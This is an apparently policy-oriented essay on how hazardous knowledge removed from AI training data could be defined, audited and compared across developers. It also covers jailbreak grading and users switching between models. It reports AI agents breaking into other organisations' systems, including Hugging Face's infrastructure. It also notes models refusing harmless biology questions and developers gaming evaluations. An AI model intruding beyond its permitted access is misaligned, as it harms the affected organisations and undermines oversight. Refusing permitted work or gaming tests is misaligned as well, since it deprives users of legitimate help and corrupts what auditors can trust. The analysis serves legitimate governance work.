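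The obvious precedent for a shared test set is WMDP, the multiple-choice test that both Anthropic's researchers and the *Deep Ignorance* team used. A consortium led by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in 2024, with 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It became the usual test for unlearning because it was public and covered several subjects. But because it is public, anyone can train a model on the questions, or remove only the knowledge they cover. The *Deep Ignorance* team also found that models could answer some of the biology questions from the wording of the options alone, and had to build a cleaned version.

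No single test has replaced WMDP. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, asks about practical laboratory problems that are hard to look up, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including question sets, attempts by biosafety experts to misuse the model, and trials that compare people working with and without it. Other organisations now keep their questions private, including Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often attackers get help with chemical or biological weapons from 54 models. In November 2026, attackers in the chemical test got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% of attempts and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4%. Like BioTIER, the tracker measures the refusal boundary. A common removal boundary would need a private successor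 to WMDP that tests what a model knows once its refusals are removed.

The nearest thing to a shared filter is a nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and announced in August 2025. It is based on NNSA indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones about power stations, medicine or coursework. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum. If other members adopted the classifier, they would have a common filter based on a government definition. But because it screens conversations, it would give them a shared boundary for refusing requests. Adapting it to training data would take separate work because web pages are very different from chats.

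An undated forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, went further and called for one standardised tool that any developer could use to filter its training text. Its author, who has a background in cybersecurity, wanted to remove hacking tools, catalogued software vulnerabilities and the techniques for exploiting them, arguing that most users never need this information. One commenter objected that the resulting model would write insecure code, which people in a hurry would put on the internet. The author replied that knowledge of common vulnerabilities and how to avoid them should probably stay in, but held to the rest of the list.

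Developers would find it hard to hold that kind of exchange about a real weapons filter, because the more detailed a shared definition is, the less of it they can safely publish. They can publish a list of risk areas or a capability threshold, but test questions have to stay private or models will learn them, and a full account of what a good filter looks for would guide readers to the dangerous literature. SecureBio, for example, did not name the theme on which nearly every model failed. Outsiders can therefore scrutinise a definition most easily where it is vaguest, which limits any author's claim to legitimacy.

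### Definitions written by companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had originally wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order that would have provided it lacked support inside the administration.

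The companies' tentative name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that it would write the rules for pre-release tests, incident reports and the approval of outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain undecided, and there was no sign of a launch by early December 2026. The reported scope does not mention training data or a definition of hazardous knowledge. Still, a body that sets testing standards has to choose what to test for. If it wrote a biology test that members had to pass, it would in effect create a shared test set, even if nobody called it a boundary.

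The planned body follows the pattern of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms. The comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that must approve most of its rules, and the AI body would have no such overseer.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but told The Straits Times that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the ...". The Indian Express reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said large companies that ask for regulation are asking for barriers against newcomers, though his remarks were mainly about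 an antitrust exemption.

Gomez has a commercial interest, and his objection applies to some forms of sharing much more than others. Expensive mandatory tests would burden a small company more than Google, as would requiring a filtering method that only the largest developers can afford. A free, ready-made filter would help small developers, who would not have to pay virologists to build one. Incumbents could still bend the definition in their favour, for instance by exempting a branch of biology that their own products depend on, and Cohere and other outsiders would be poorly placed to notice.

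His later conduct fits his stated position. In November 2026 Cohere signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and six governments. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories promised to develop common technical standards and keep to them. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Cohere was nonetheless willing to commit to common standards with its larger rivals once governments were involved.

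The companies have partly conceded that they should not settle the definition alone. The Frontier Model Forum writes that decisions about acceptable risk require public debate and governance structures that represent collective values. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for harmonised transparency rules and stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Only developers have access to the training text and to the results of removing parts of it, so they are needed to build a filter, but that is a weak reason to let them decide alone what the filter is for.

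### Definitions written by scientists

Independent scientists could write a common definition because they know the subject and don't sell chatbots. Of the candidates, the data levels for pathogens have the broadest backing, though it is easy to overstate. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) credits more than 100 researchers with endorsing the framework. In their companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues write more narrowly that the group endorsed controls on data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on limits for genetic engineering. The five levels came afterwards as a proposal for how such controls might work, so the endorsement does not settle whether a particular dataset belongs at level 2 or level 3.

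Scientists also have interests, since virologists who grade virology data decide which of their colleagues get easy access to it and are among those most affected by restrictions. This may make them careful to avoid removing too much, or too lenient about danger. Their definitions aren't binding, so a company can adopt only the parts it likes. They also cannot write a complete definition for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic needed the NNSA's help with its classifier because only people with access to that knowledge can judge which questions come close to it.

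### Definitions written by governments

A government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, see classified information and answer to voters. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and many other organisations in asking the Senate to let government rather than companies set binding safety standards. They wanted Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed. In California, recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November would have the state write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing both during training and before release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Rules that cover training could in principle specify what knowledge a developer removes. The four advisers named in the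 article specialise in technology and its governance, and none has a stated background in pathogens or weapons, so the state would need other people to write rules on what to remove.

The federal government's framework for testing AI models shows that official authorship does not by itself bring legitimacy. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had finished the testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that outsiders cannot tell what standards the government applies, and that nobody has to publish the results or even admit to taking part. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still pressing for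 its release on 6 October. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from late November, describes it as a framework for cybersecurity evaluations, so it may not cover biology.

The good reasons to hide test questions do not apply to the categories being tested, and the United States publishes its laboratory biosafety levels without apparent harm. People affected by a secret official definition cannot contest it, just as they cannot contest a company's private one. The White House's later accord with six technology companies leaves the substance to the signatories. They have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

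The fullest plan for a government definition is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026). It names no author, so readers cannot weigh the interests behind it as they can with Gomez. Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

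This proposal is for grading models, which places it near the capability threshold on the scale of sharing. It would replace the six companies' differing definitions of "significant" help with one official definition. It would not settle how to treat particular documents or topics unless the agencies made removal one of the required safeguards, which the proposal does not specify.

The proposal rests on two precedents, nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels, and biosafety levels are the better guide. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can measure. Biosafety levels depend on expert judgement about an organism and the work a laboratory does with it. An AI hazard scale would also depend on judgement, because nobody can measure a language model's knowledge of virology the way an inspector measures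 radioactive material. Six months is a short time for several agencies to agree on what the evidence means.

The proposal's chances improved with the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Republican senator Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

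### Whether an official list would stay narrow

If governments wrote the definition, that would answer the charge that companies are writing rules for their own benefit, but it would raise the worry that officials will add subjects for political reasons. The Chinese standard was meant to control political content from the beginning, so it isn't an example of a safety list that later widened. It does show that the same administrative tools can serve both safety and political control. A list of risks, a rule for sampling documents and a duty to reject bad sources work equally well on nerve agents and on criticism of the government.

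The hazard-scale proposal guards against this by restricting the examiners who check safeguards to national security, with no say over content moderation or business decisions. But the agencies that write the levels face no similar limit beyond the three named areas, and "loss of control" is already much vaguer than weapons. Lists can also grow without any political motive. The forum post that proposed a standard filter for hacking knowledge suggested in passing that one might also exclude information on AI safety or energy production, including solar panels.

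An official list can also shrink for political reasons. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight soon after returning to office. An administration that regards the danger as a hoax could set the hazard levels so high that no model reached them, giving companies official permission to do less than they do now. The coalition that wrote to the Senate partly anticipated this by asking for a federal floor, which developers and states could exceed.

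A published criterion of physical harm would do more to keep the definition from widening than the choice of who writes it. If a subject could be listed only when knowledge of it would substantially help someone kill many people, officials would struggle to justify adding a political one. The CBRN areas suit such a criterion, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that governments generally recognise these risks, which is less true of other concerns about AI. A narrow list would therefore be easier to defend abroad, which matters because an American definition would not bind Moonshot AI and people everywhere use American models.

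How much the criterion protects depends on how much developers share. An official who wanted to stretch a public capability threshold to cover a political subject would have to argue openly that the subject helps beginners build weapons. With a shared filter, the official could instead add a few hundred documents to the classifier's confidential training examples. Users notice when a model refuses to answer, but few would notice that every developer's next model had been trained without text about the subject.

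## What auditors could compare under a common definition

When a developer claims to have removed hazardous knowledge from a model, an auditor has to check what the developer counted as hazardous, how much of that its filter caught, what hazardous knowledge remains in the finished model, and what harmless knowledge the filter also removed. Each developer currently chooses its own definition of hazardous knowledge, and the other three results depend on that definition.

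### The four checks

The auditor starts with the written definition, which has to be specific enough that two biologists would sort most of the same hundred documents the same way. If they disagree about thirty, the later figures mean little, because the share of hazardous documents that a filter caught depends on who did the sorting. The auditor also has to compare the written definition with the examples used to train the classifier, which may reflect a different definition.

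Next the auditor estimates the share of matching documents that the filter removed. Missed documents are much harder to count than deleted ones. Suppose a training set has a billion documents, 100,000 of them hazardous, and the filter removes 95% of those. The 5,000 it missed are scattered among roughly a billion others, so an expert reading at random would read about 200,000 documents, on average, to find each one.

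Two other methods take less work. The auditor can read mostly documents that the classifier scored just below its cut-off, which finds near misses but not hazardous documents that scored far below it. Or the auditor can run the filter on a reference set of documents that experts have already judged hazardous and count how many it flags. That count is reliable only if the reference set resembles real web pages, which the artificial test documents in Anthropic's experiment apparently did not.

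To measure remaining capability, the auditor questions the finished model about the removed subjects. The developer has to supply a version without refusal training, or the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to answer. The auditor also has to compare the score with the score from guessing and with that of the same model trained on unfiltered text. The unfiltered model usually doesn't exist, because few developers would train a frontier model twice for an audit. A developer can instead train two smaller models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, but the auditor then has to assume that the effect carries over to the large model.

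The last check is whether filtering also removed harmless knowledge. A filter that deleted every document would remove 100% of the hazardous ones, so auditors can't judge a filter by its removal figure alone. Experts can read a sample of the deleted documents and count the harmless ones, and the auditor can test the model on ordinary subjects close to the boundary of the definition.

These comparisons require more access than outsiders usually get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. To audit the removal of hazardous knowledge, they would need the filter, samples of the training text from both sides of its cut-off, and a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

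### Two developers who both report 95%

In this invented example, Developers A and B each train a model on a billion documents. Biologists have written a common definition that covers how to acquire dangerous pathogens and how to engineer viruses. Each developer's documents include 100,000 that meet this definition, 20,000 on acquisition and 80,000 on engineering. Developer A's own definition covers only acquisition, while Developer B's covers both. The auditor has a reference set of 1,000 documents in the same proportions and 400 private multiple-choice questions on the two subjects.

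| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that meet the developer's own definition | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Of those, removed | 19,000 | 95,000 |
| Removal the developer reports | 95% | 95% |
| Reference documents the filter catches, of 1,000 | 230 | 950 |
| Accuracy on the hazardous questions (unfiltered model 60%, guessing 25%) | 55% | 33% |
| Accuracy on ordinary biology (unfiltered model 80%) | 80% | 70% |

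Both developers reported truthfully. A's filter caught 190 of the 200 reference documents on acquisition, but only 40 of the 800 on engineering, which it was never built to find. The unfiltered model scored 35 points above guessing, compared with 30 for A's model and 8 for B's. With 400 questions, chance can shift a score by about five points either way, so A's filter may have had no effect on what the model knows about the two subjects together. B's result came with a ten-point drop in ordinary biology, which its removal figure also did not show.

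Separate definitions also let a developer raise its reported removal rate without improving its filter. Suppose A's filter missed all 800 documents about one way of acquiring pathogens, and 200 others. If A dropped that topic from its definition, 19,200 documents would match, and A could report 99% removal for the same model. Under a common definition, A would not control how many documents match.

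Outside testers already have to supply a common definition when they compare what models refuse. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes a test, since retired, for which Scale AI wrote its own definitions of harm because companies' definitions differ. The test covered only harms that nearly all companies would agree a model should guard against. This made the comparison fair but left out the disputed cases, which would make up most of an auditor's work on dual-use biology.

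### What the same score can still conceal

Suppose a third invented developer, C, also catches 95% of the reference set, but its training text includes a large archive of scientific papers and so contains a million hazardous documents. C's filter leaves in 50,000 of them, compared with 5,000 for B's. The two filters may also perform differently on messy web pages, even though they did equally well on the reference documents. A larger model may learn more than a smaller one from the same remaining documents. The test of remaining capability measures the combined effect, but an auditor can't tell from it whether a poor result came from the filter, the text or the size of the model.

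If C publishes its model's files and B does not, only C's model has to withstand outsiders' attempts to restore the missing knowledge by retraining it. A common definition of hazardous knowledge does not specify how many steps or what data auditors should use to test a model's resistance to retraining. Auditors would have to set a schedule, for instance testing every model after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps on the same text.

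Search tools can remove a difference between models that an audit measured correctly. In the invented example, A's model scored 22 points above B's on the hazardous questions. If both scored 70% with web search, a user with a search tool would gain nothing from choosing A. Auditors would therefore need to run the questions with and without search. Developers would need these testing rules even if they shared a definition, but they could agree on them without one.

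### The complaint from Europe

The fullest published complaint about comparability is *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, released by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how. The paper finds that the existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion, and that their biological evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that providers have concentrated on the standard public version of a model and paid less consistent attention to versions for trusted users, which may carry a different risk. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these providers, can see little of how they respond to worrying results.

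*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers choose different methods depending on their resources, the abilities they expect the model to have and where they will deploy it, and that some methods give stronger evidence than others.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access versions;
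- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards perform against biological misuse, and how well they hold up under attack;
- attach a named response to each capability threshold;
- report in a standard format how much help a model gives with biology.

None of the five calls for developers to agree on what a model should not know. A and B could both report "95%" in a standard format even if they had tested for different knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under it, a developer discloses what it tested, how, and how the results affected its decisions. If A followed it, a careful reader would see that A had tested only for acquisition, but could not work out how A's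 model would do on engineering.

An earlier proposal, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), gets closer. It proposes that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless requests. Someone would have to write those categories and decide which requests are harmless. In practice that is a common definition, although it would apply to what models refuse and not to what developers remove.

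The EU may acquire such a benchmark without any agreement among developers. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations in a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so it has some stake in the standardised evaluations it recommends. Its finding that methods vary does not depend on that stake, since the Forum, whose members would bear the cost, reports the same.

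### What audits must cover today

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, comes closest to covering the removal of hazardous knowledge. It lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure, and signatories promise that their measures will be robust enough to withstand attacks such as retraining. But it suggests filtering data that might teach a model bad habits, such as misrepresenting its own reasoning. Signatories describe their training data to the AI Office in general terms. They also list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, but there is no matching list of topics it should know nothing about.

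The Code does provide the access needed to test remaining capability. After release, signatories give several independent evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than an existing one. Signatories may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the first audits come a year later, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The audits will apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set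 amount of computing. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, examines its internal controls, and reports any material deviations. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

Under the Act, each company writes the framework that defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor could therefore find both A and B compliant without discovering that they had removed different things. Cooley notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York require no independent audit at all. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed a state register of AI auditors, which would help settle who may audit but not what they should look for.

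The six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of December 2026. According to CNA (2026), they will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The controls they describe are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". These controls respond to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and do not concern what models know about weapons.

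OpenAI's first appointments follow the same priority. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would detect it if they did not. OpenAI is offering unusually deep access, which may include training data, source code and unfinished models, depending on the evaluation. An auditor checking whether hazardous knowledge had been removed from a model would need much the same access. OpenAI has so far given none of the four that task, so no current audit duty specifies what knowledge a model should lack.

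### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The large developers have begun to build a shared scale for grading attacks on safeguards, though it does not grade the removal of knowledge. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which grades the severity of jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors, which Kumari lists in *Explained* as the capability the jailbreak unlocks (capability gain), how broad that capability is, how easily someone could use the technique, and how easily others could discover it.

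Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that capability gain and breadth make up severity, while ease of use and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The framework adds the two to give a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A technique that anyone can look up, that a novice can run, and that works for several kinds of attack would score 3 on the other three factors. But if it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, its gain is 0 and the framework leaves it to companies' ordinary procedures.

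The scale shifts over time because it uses existing tools as a baseline. Anthropic proposed a very similar scale in July 2026, although nobody has confirmed that the Forum's draft derives from it. Anthropic illustrated the shift with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. In Anthropic's version, reviewers may raise the total but not lower it.

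An audit of removal could use this method, but its baseline would change as new tools became available, which is already a problem for the companies' capability thresholds. Auditors would have to record which tools they treated as available, or nobody could compare grades from different years. A rival could lower everyone's grades by releasing a model with fewer safeguards, since other models count as existing tools.

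The draft framework covers only cyberattacks. Testers can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it is much harder to test a pathogen safely. Several of the framework's scores, such as how much skill a technique demands, require judgement, so two companies could rate the same jailbreak differently. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

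### Training for the test

The main objection to any shared test is that developers will optimise for it. Once a score decides whether a model passes, a company has reason to improve it in the easiest way. It could remove only the knowledge the questions cover, which is possible with WMDP because its questions are public, or train the model to answer them incorrectly. The model would then pass the audit with most of its hazardous knowledge intact. If every developer did this, regulators would receive reassuring but meaningless scores from the whole industry.

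Test designers usually keep some questions secret so that developers cannot filter for them. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards against national-security risks, has more than 1,010 prompts written by experts, of which 500 are public. It also pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one, so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything. An auditor can compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. If a filtered model scored 27% on the public questions and 45% on private ones of equal difficulty, its developer would have removed the answers to the public questions rather than knowledge of the subject.

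Keeping questions secret takes work, because a model on the developer's own servers receives every question the auditor asks. Signatories to the EU Code address part of this problem by promising not to train on independent evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. Auditors can also replace questions regularly, but this is slow and expensive in biology. Replacing a third of BioTIER's questions every year would mean writing and reviewing about 180 new ones. Auditors would also have to keep some old questions to tell whether a change in scores came from the models or from harder questions.

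Held-out questions therefore reduce the problem, but they have a drawback and don't help with subjects that the definition omits. Separate definitions are easier to exploit, however, because a developer can rewrite its own definition without access to the test, as Developer A could to reach 99%.

Somebody trustworthy would have to hold the test questions, but the organisations best able to write them tend to work for the companies they would be testing. Gray Swan (2026) addresses this conflict by funding its own public tests, keeping editorial control of the findings and publishing a conflict-of-interest policy, though it still runs private evaluations for AI developers. A government body could hold the questions instead, but it would need its own virologists, and outsiders would still have to trust questions they could not see.

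## Users who switch to a model with a looser boundary

Even a thorough audit covers only one developer's models. Someone who can't get an answer from a strict model can ask another developer's looser model a minute later, often for free. The effect of a strict boundary therefore depends partly on what hazardous knowledge other models contain.

### The knowledge that every model lacks

Consider a person who can use two developers' models. If one developer removed a hazardous topic and the other left it in, this person can learn about it from the second model. The topic stays out of reach only if both developers removed it. With a third model, all three must have removed it, and so on for any number of models. So if users can move freely between models, developers withhold from them only the knowledge that every available model lacks. If R₁ is the set of topics that the first developer removed,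 R₂ the second developer's set, and so on, then the withheld knowledge W is the intersection of these sets:

W = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

In an invented example, specialists list 100 hazardous topics. Developer D removes 40 of them, E removes 35 and F removes 30, and 15 topics are on all three developers' lists. Someone who uses only D's model can't learn about 40 of the topics, while someone who uses all three models can learn about all but 15. That number stays at 15 however the other removals overlap, and the table shows one possible pattern.

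| Who removed the topic | Number of topics | Where a user of all three models can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| D, E and F | 15 | Nowhere |
| D and E only | 7 | F's model |
| D and F only | 5 | E's model |
| E and F only | 3 | D's model |
| One developer only | 30 (D 13, E 10, F 7) | The other two models |
| Nobody | 40 | Any of the three |

The strictest developer, D, has the least power to change how many topics are out of reach. If D removed all 100 topics, that number would rise only from 15 to 18, because only 3 topics are available from D's model alone. F, the loosest developer, could raise it to 22 by removing the 7 topics it still covers that D and E lack.

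A new model can lower the number of topics missing from every model but never raise it. Suppose developer G releases a model that lacks 20 topics, including 12 of the 15 that the other three developers all removed. The number falls from 15 to 12. If G removes nothing, it falls to zero, and anyone willing to use G's model can get everything the other three removed.

This arithmetic is also the best argument for an agreement. If D, E and F each removed every topic that at least two of them already remove, D would add 3 topics, E would add 5 and F would add 7. The number of topics out of reach would double from 15 to 30, but only if G also took part. If G kept to its own 20 topics, no more than 20 could be out of reach.

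The same rule applies to refusals. In BioTIER, only about 2.5% of refusals of dangerous and dual-use questions were common to all 52 models. This figure gives old and weak models the same weight as the best ones and assumes that a user would try them all.

### When switching is costly or a model is weak

Many people give up after one refusal. Suppose 1,000 people ask D's model about a topic that only D has removed, and 900 of them never try another model. D has kept the topic from those 900 people, although under the intersection rule its removal achieved nothing. The 100 who persist probably include most of the people who seriously intended to use the knowledge. A developer-specific boundary therefore works better against people who act on impulse than against people who plan.

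Price does little to discourage the planners. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of running a long simulated cyberattack with several models. A run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far in the attack.

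If F required identity checks, an anonymous user would be left with D and E, and 22 topics would be out of reach. If D required them instead, the user would still have E and F, and only 18 topics would be out of reach. Checks are therefore most useful at the developer with the loosest boundary, which has the least reason to introduce them.

Current checks mostly let verified scientists past a strict boundary, but don't stop an unverified person from using a looser company's public model. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted access programmes, which vet people before giving them advanced capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects such programmes in science to build on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for dangerous material.

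A model can also contain knowledge that it is too weak to apply. It might have trained on papers about a laboratory technique and still be unable to work out why someone's attempt failed. In the example, F's model is the only source for 7 topics. If it is too weak to help anyone use them, 22 topics are effectively out of reach instead of 15. This protection lasts until F, or anyone else who leaves those topics in, releases a better model.

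Users can also split a task between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can cause harm by combining models that are each safe on their own. The intersection rule doesn't account for this because it treats every topic as something a model either has or lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed well when a passage supplied the missing knowledge, so D's model might still be useful to someone who had learned the essentials from F's. The rule overstates what people who give up easily can do and understates what people who combine models well can do.

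### Evidence that people use several models

Developers' threat reports describe misuse that spans several companies' models. OpenAI's October 2025 report included an influence operation of Russian origin that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. Its February 2026 report describes a case closer to switching after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked for help with a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

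These reports show that some users switch models, but not how often. A company sees only its own accounts, and it publishes only the cases it catches. The examples also concern propaganda, where a weaker model is usually good enough. Someone who needed expert help in a laboratory would have fewer models to choose from.

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions and published her study in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the former members named six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both factions had specialist units that ran accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.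 Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and instead sent questions to commanders or these units, who put them to the AI systems and passed back the answers.

Former members described refusals as manageable. Trained users tried to get round them, asked outside trainers for help, and moved to another account if a company blocked one. HSToday does not say that anyone took a refused question to another company's model, but a unit that already pays for several platforms loses almost nothing by trying the next one. It is in nearly the same position as the user in the example who has all three models.

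The study relies on former members' memories, and Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same tactics would work against the latest safeguards. The group used AI for explosives, conventional weapons and tactics, and none of the removal boundaries that developers have described covers conventional explosives, so the study does not show a boundary for CBRN knowledge failing. Some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, so a group with this kind of organisation could plausibly turn to CBRN questions later.

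Legitimate users switch as well. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes one case in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July an autonomous system of AI agents, later found to be OpenAI's, broke into part of the company's infrastructure. Staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which meant submitting real attack commands. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because, the company writes, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

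Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and it reported the problem to the companies concerned. But it advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. If many defenders follow this advice, strict refusal boundaries will move some legitimate work from services that companies monitor to models they can't monitor.

Biologists have similar reasons to switch. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5.5 refused most of SecureBio's harmless biology questions for a time, but most models in BioTIER answered nearly all of them. If one model refused a biologist's harmless question, the biologist could usually find another that would answer it.

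The Hugging Face case doesn't show that biologists often switch to looser models, because it concerns security and a single company with the machines and staff to run a large model itself. To measure switching in biology, someone would have to follow a group of researchers and record what they did after each refusal, such as rephrasing the question, applying for trusted access, using a rival's model or giving up. The results would help estimate how much a strict boundary hinders science and how much it hurts the developer that sets it.

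### Open-weight models limit any agreement

An agreement among companies that run their models on their own servers would not cover models that anyone can download. One of these is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

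In other tests, GLM-5.2 was less permissive than that, but still more permissive than American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. In BioTIER, it refused a third of the dangerous and dual-use questions. The results may differ because the tests used different tasks.

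In the invented example, an open-weight model that keeps every topic has the same effect as G's model with nothing removed. AISI notes that once an open-weight model's files are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. Every open-weight model ever released therefore counts towards the intersection. Even if all open-weight developers joined an agreement, people could still download GLM-5.2 with whatever hazardous knowledge it contains. The agreement could only limit what later, more capable models add.

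The benefit of a shared definition depends on how far downloadable (open-weight) models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its 2025 estimate was about three months.

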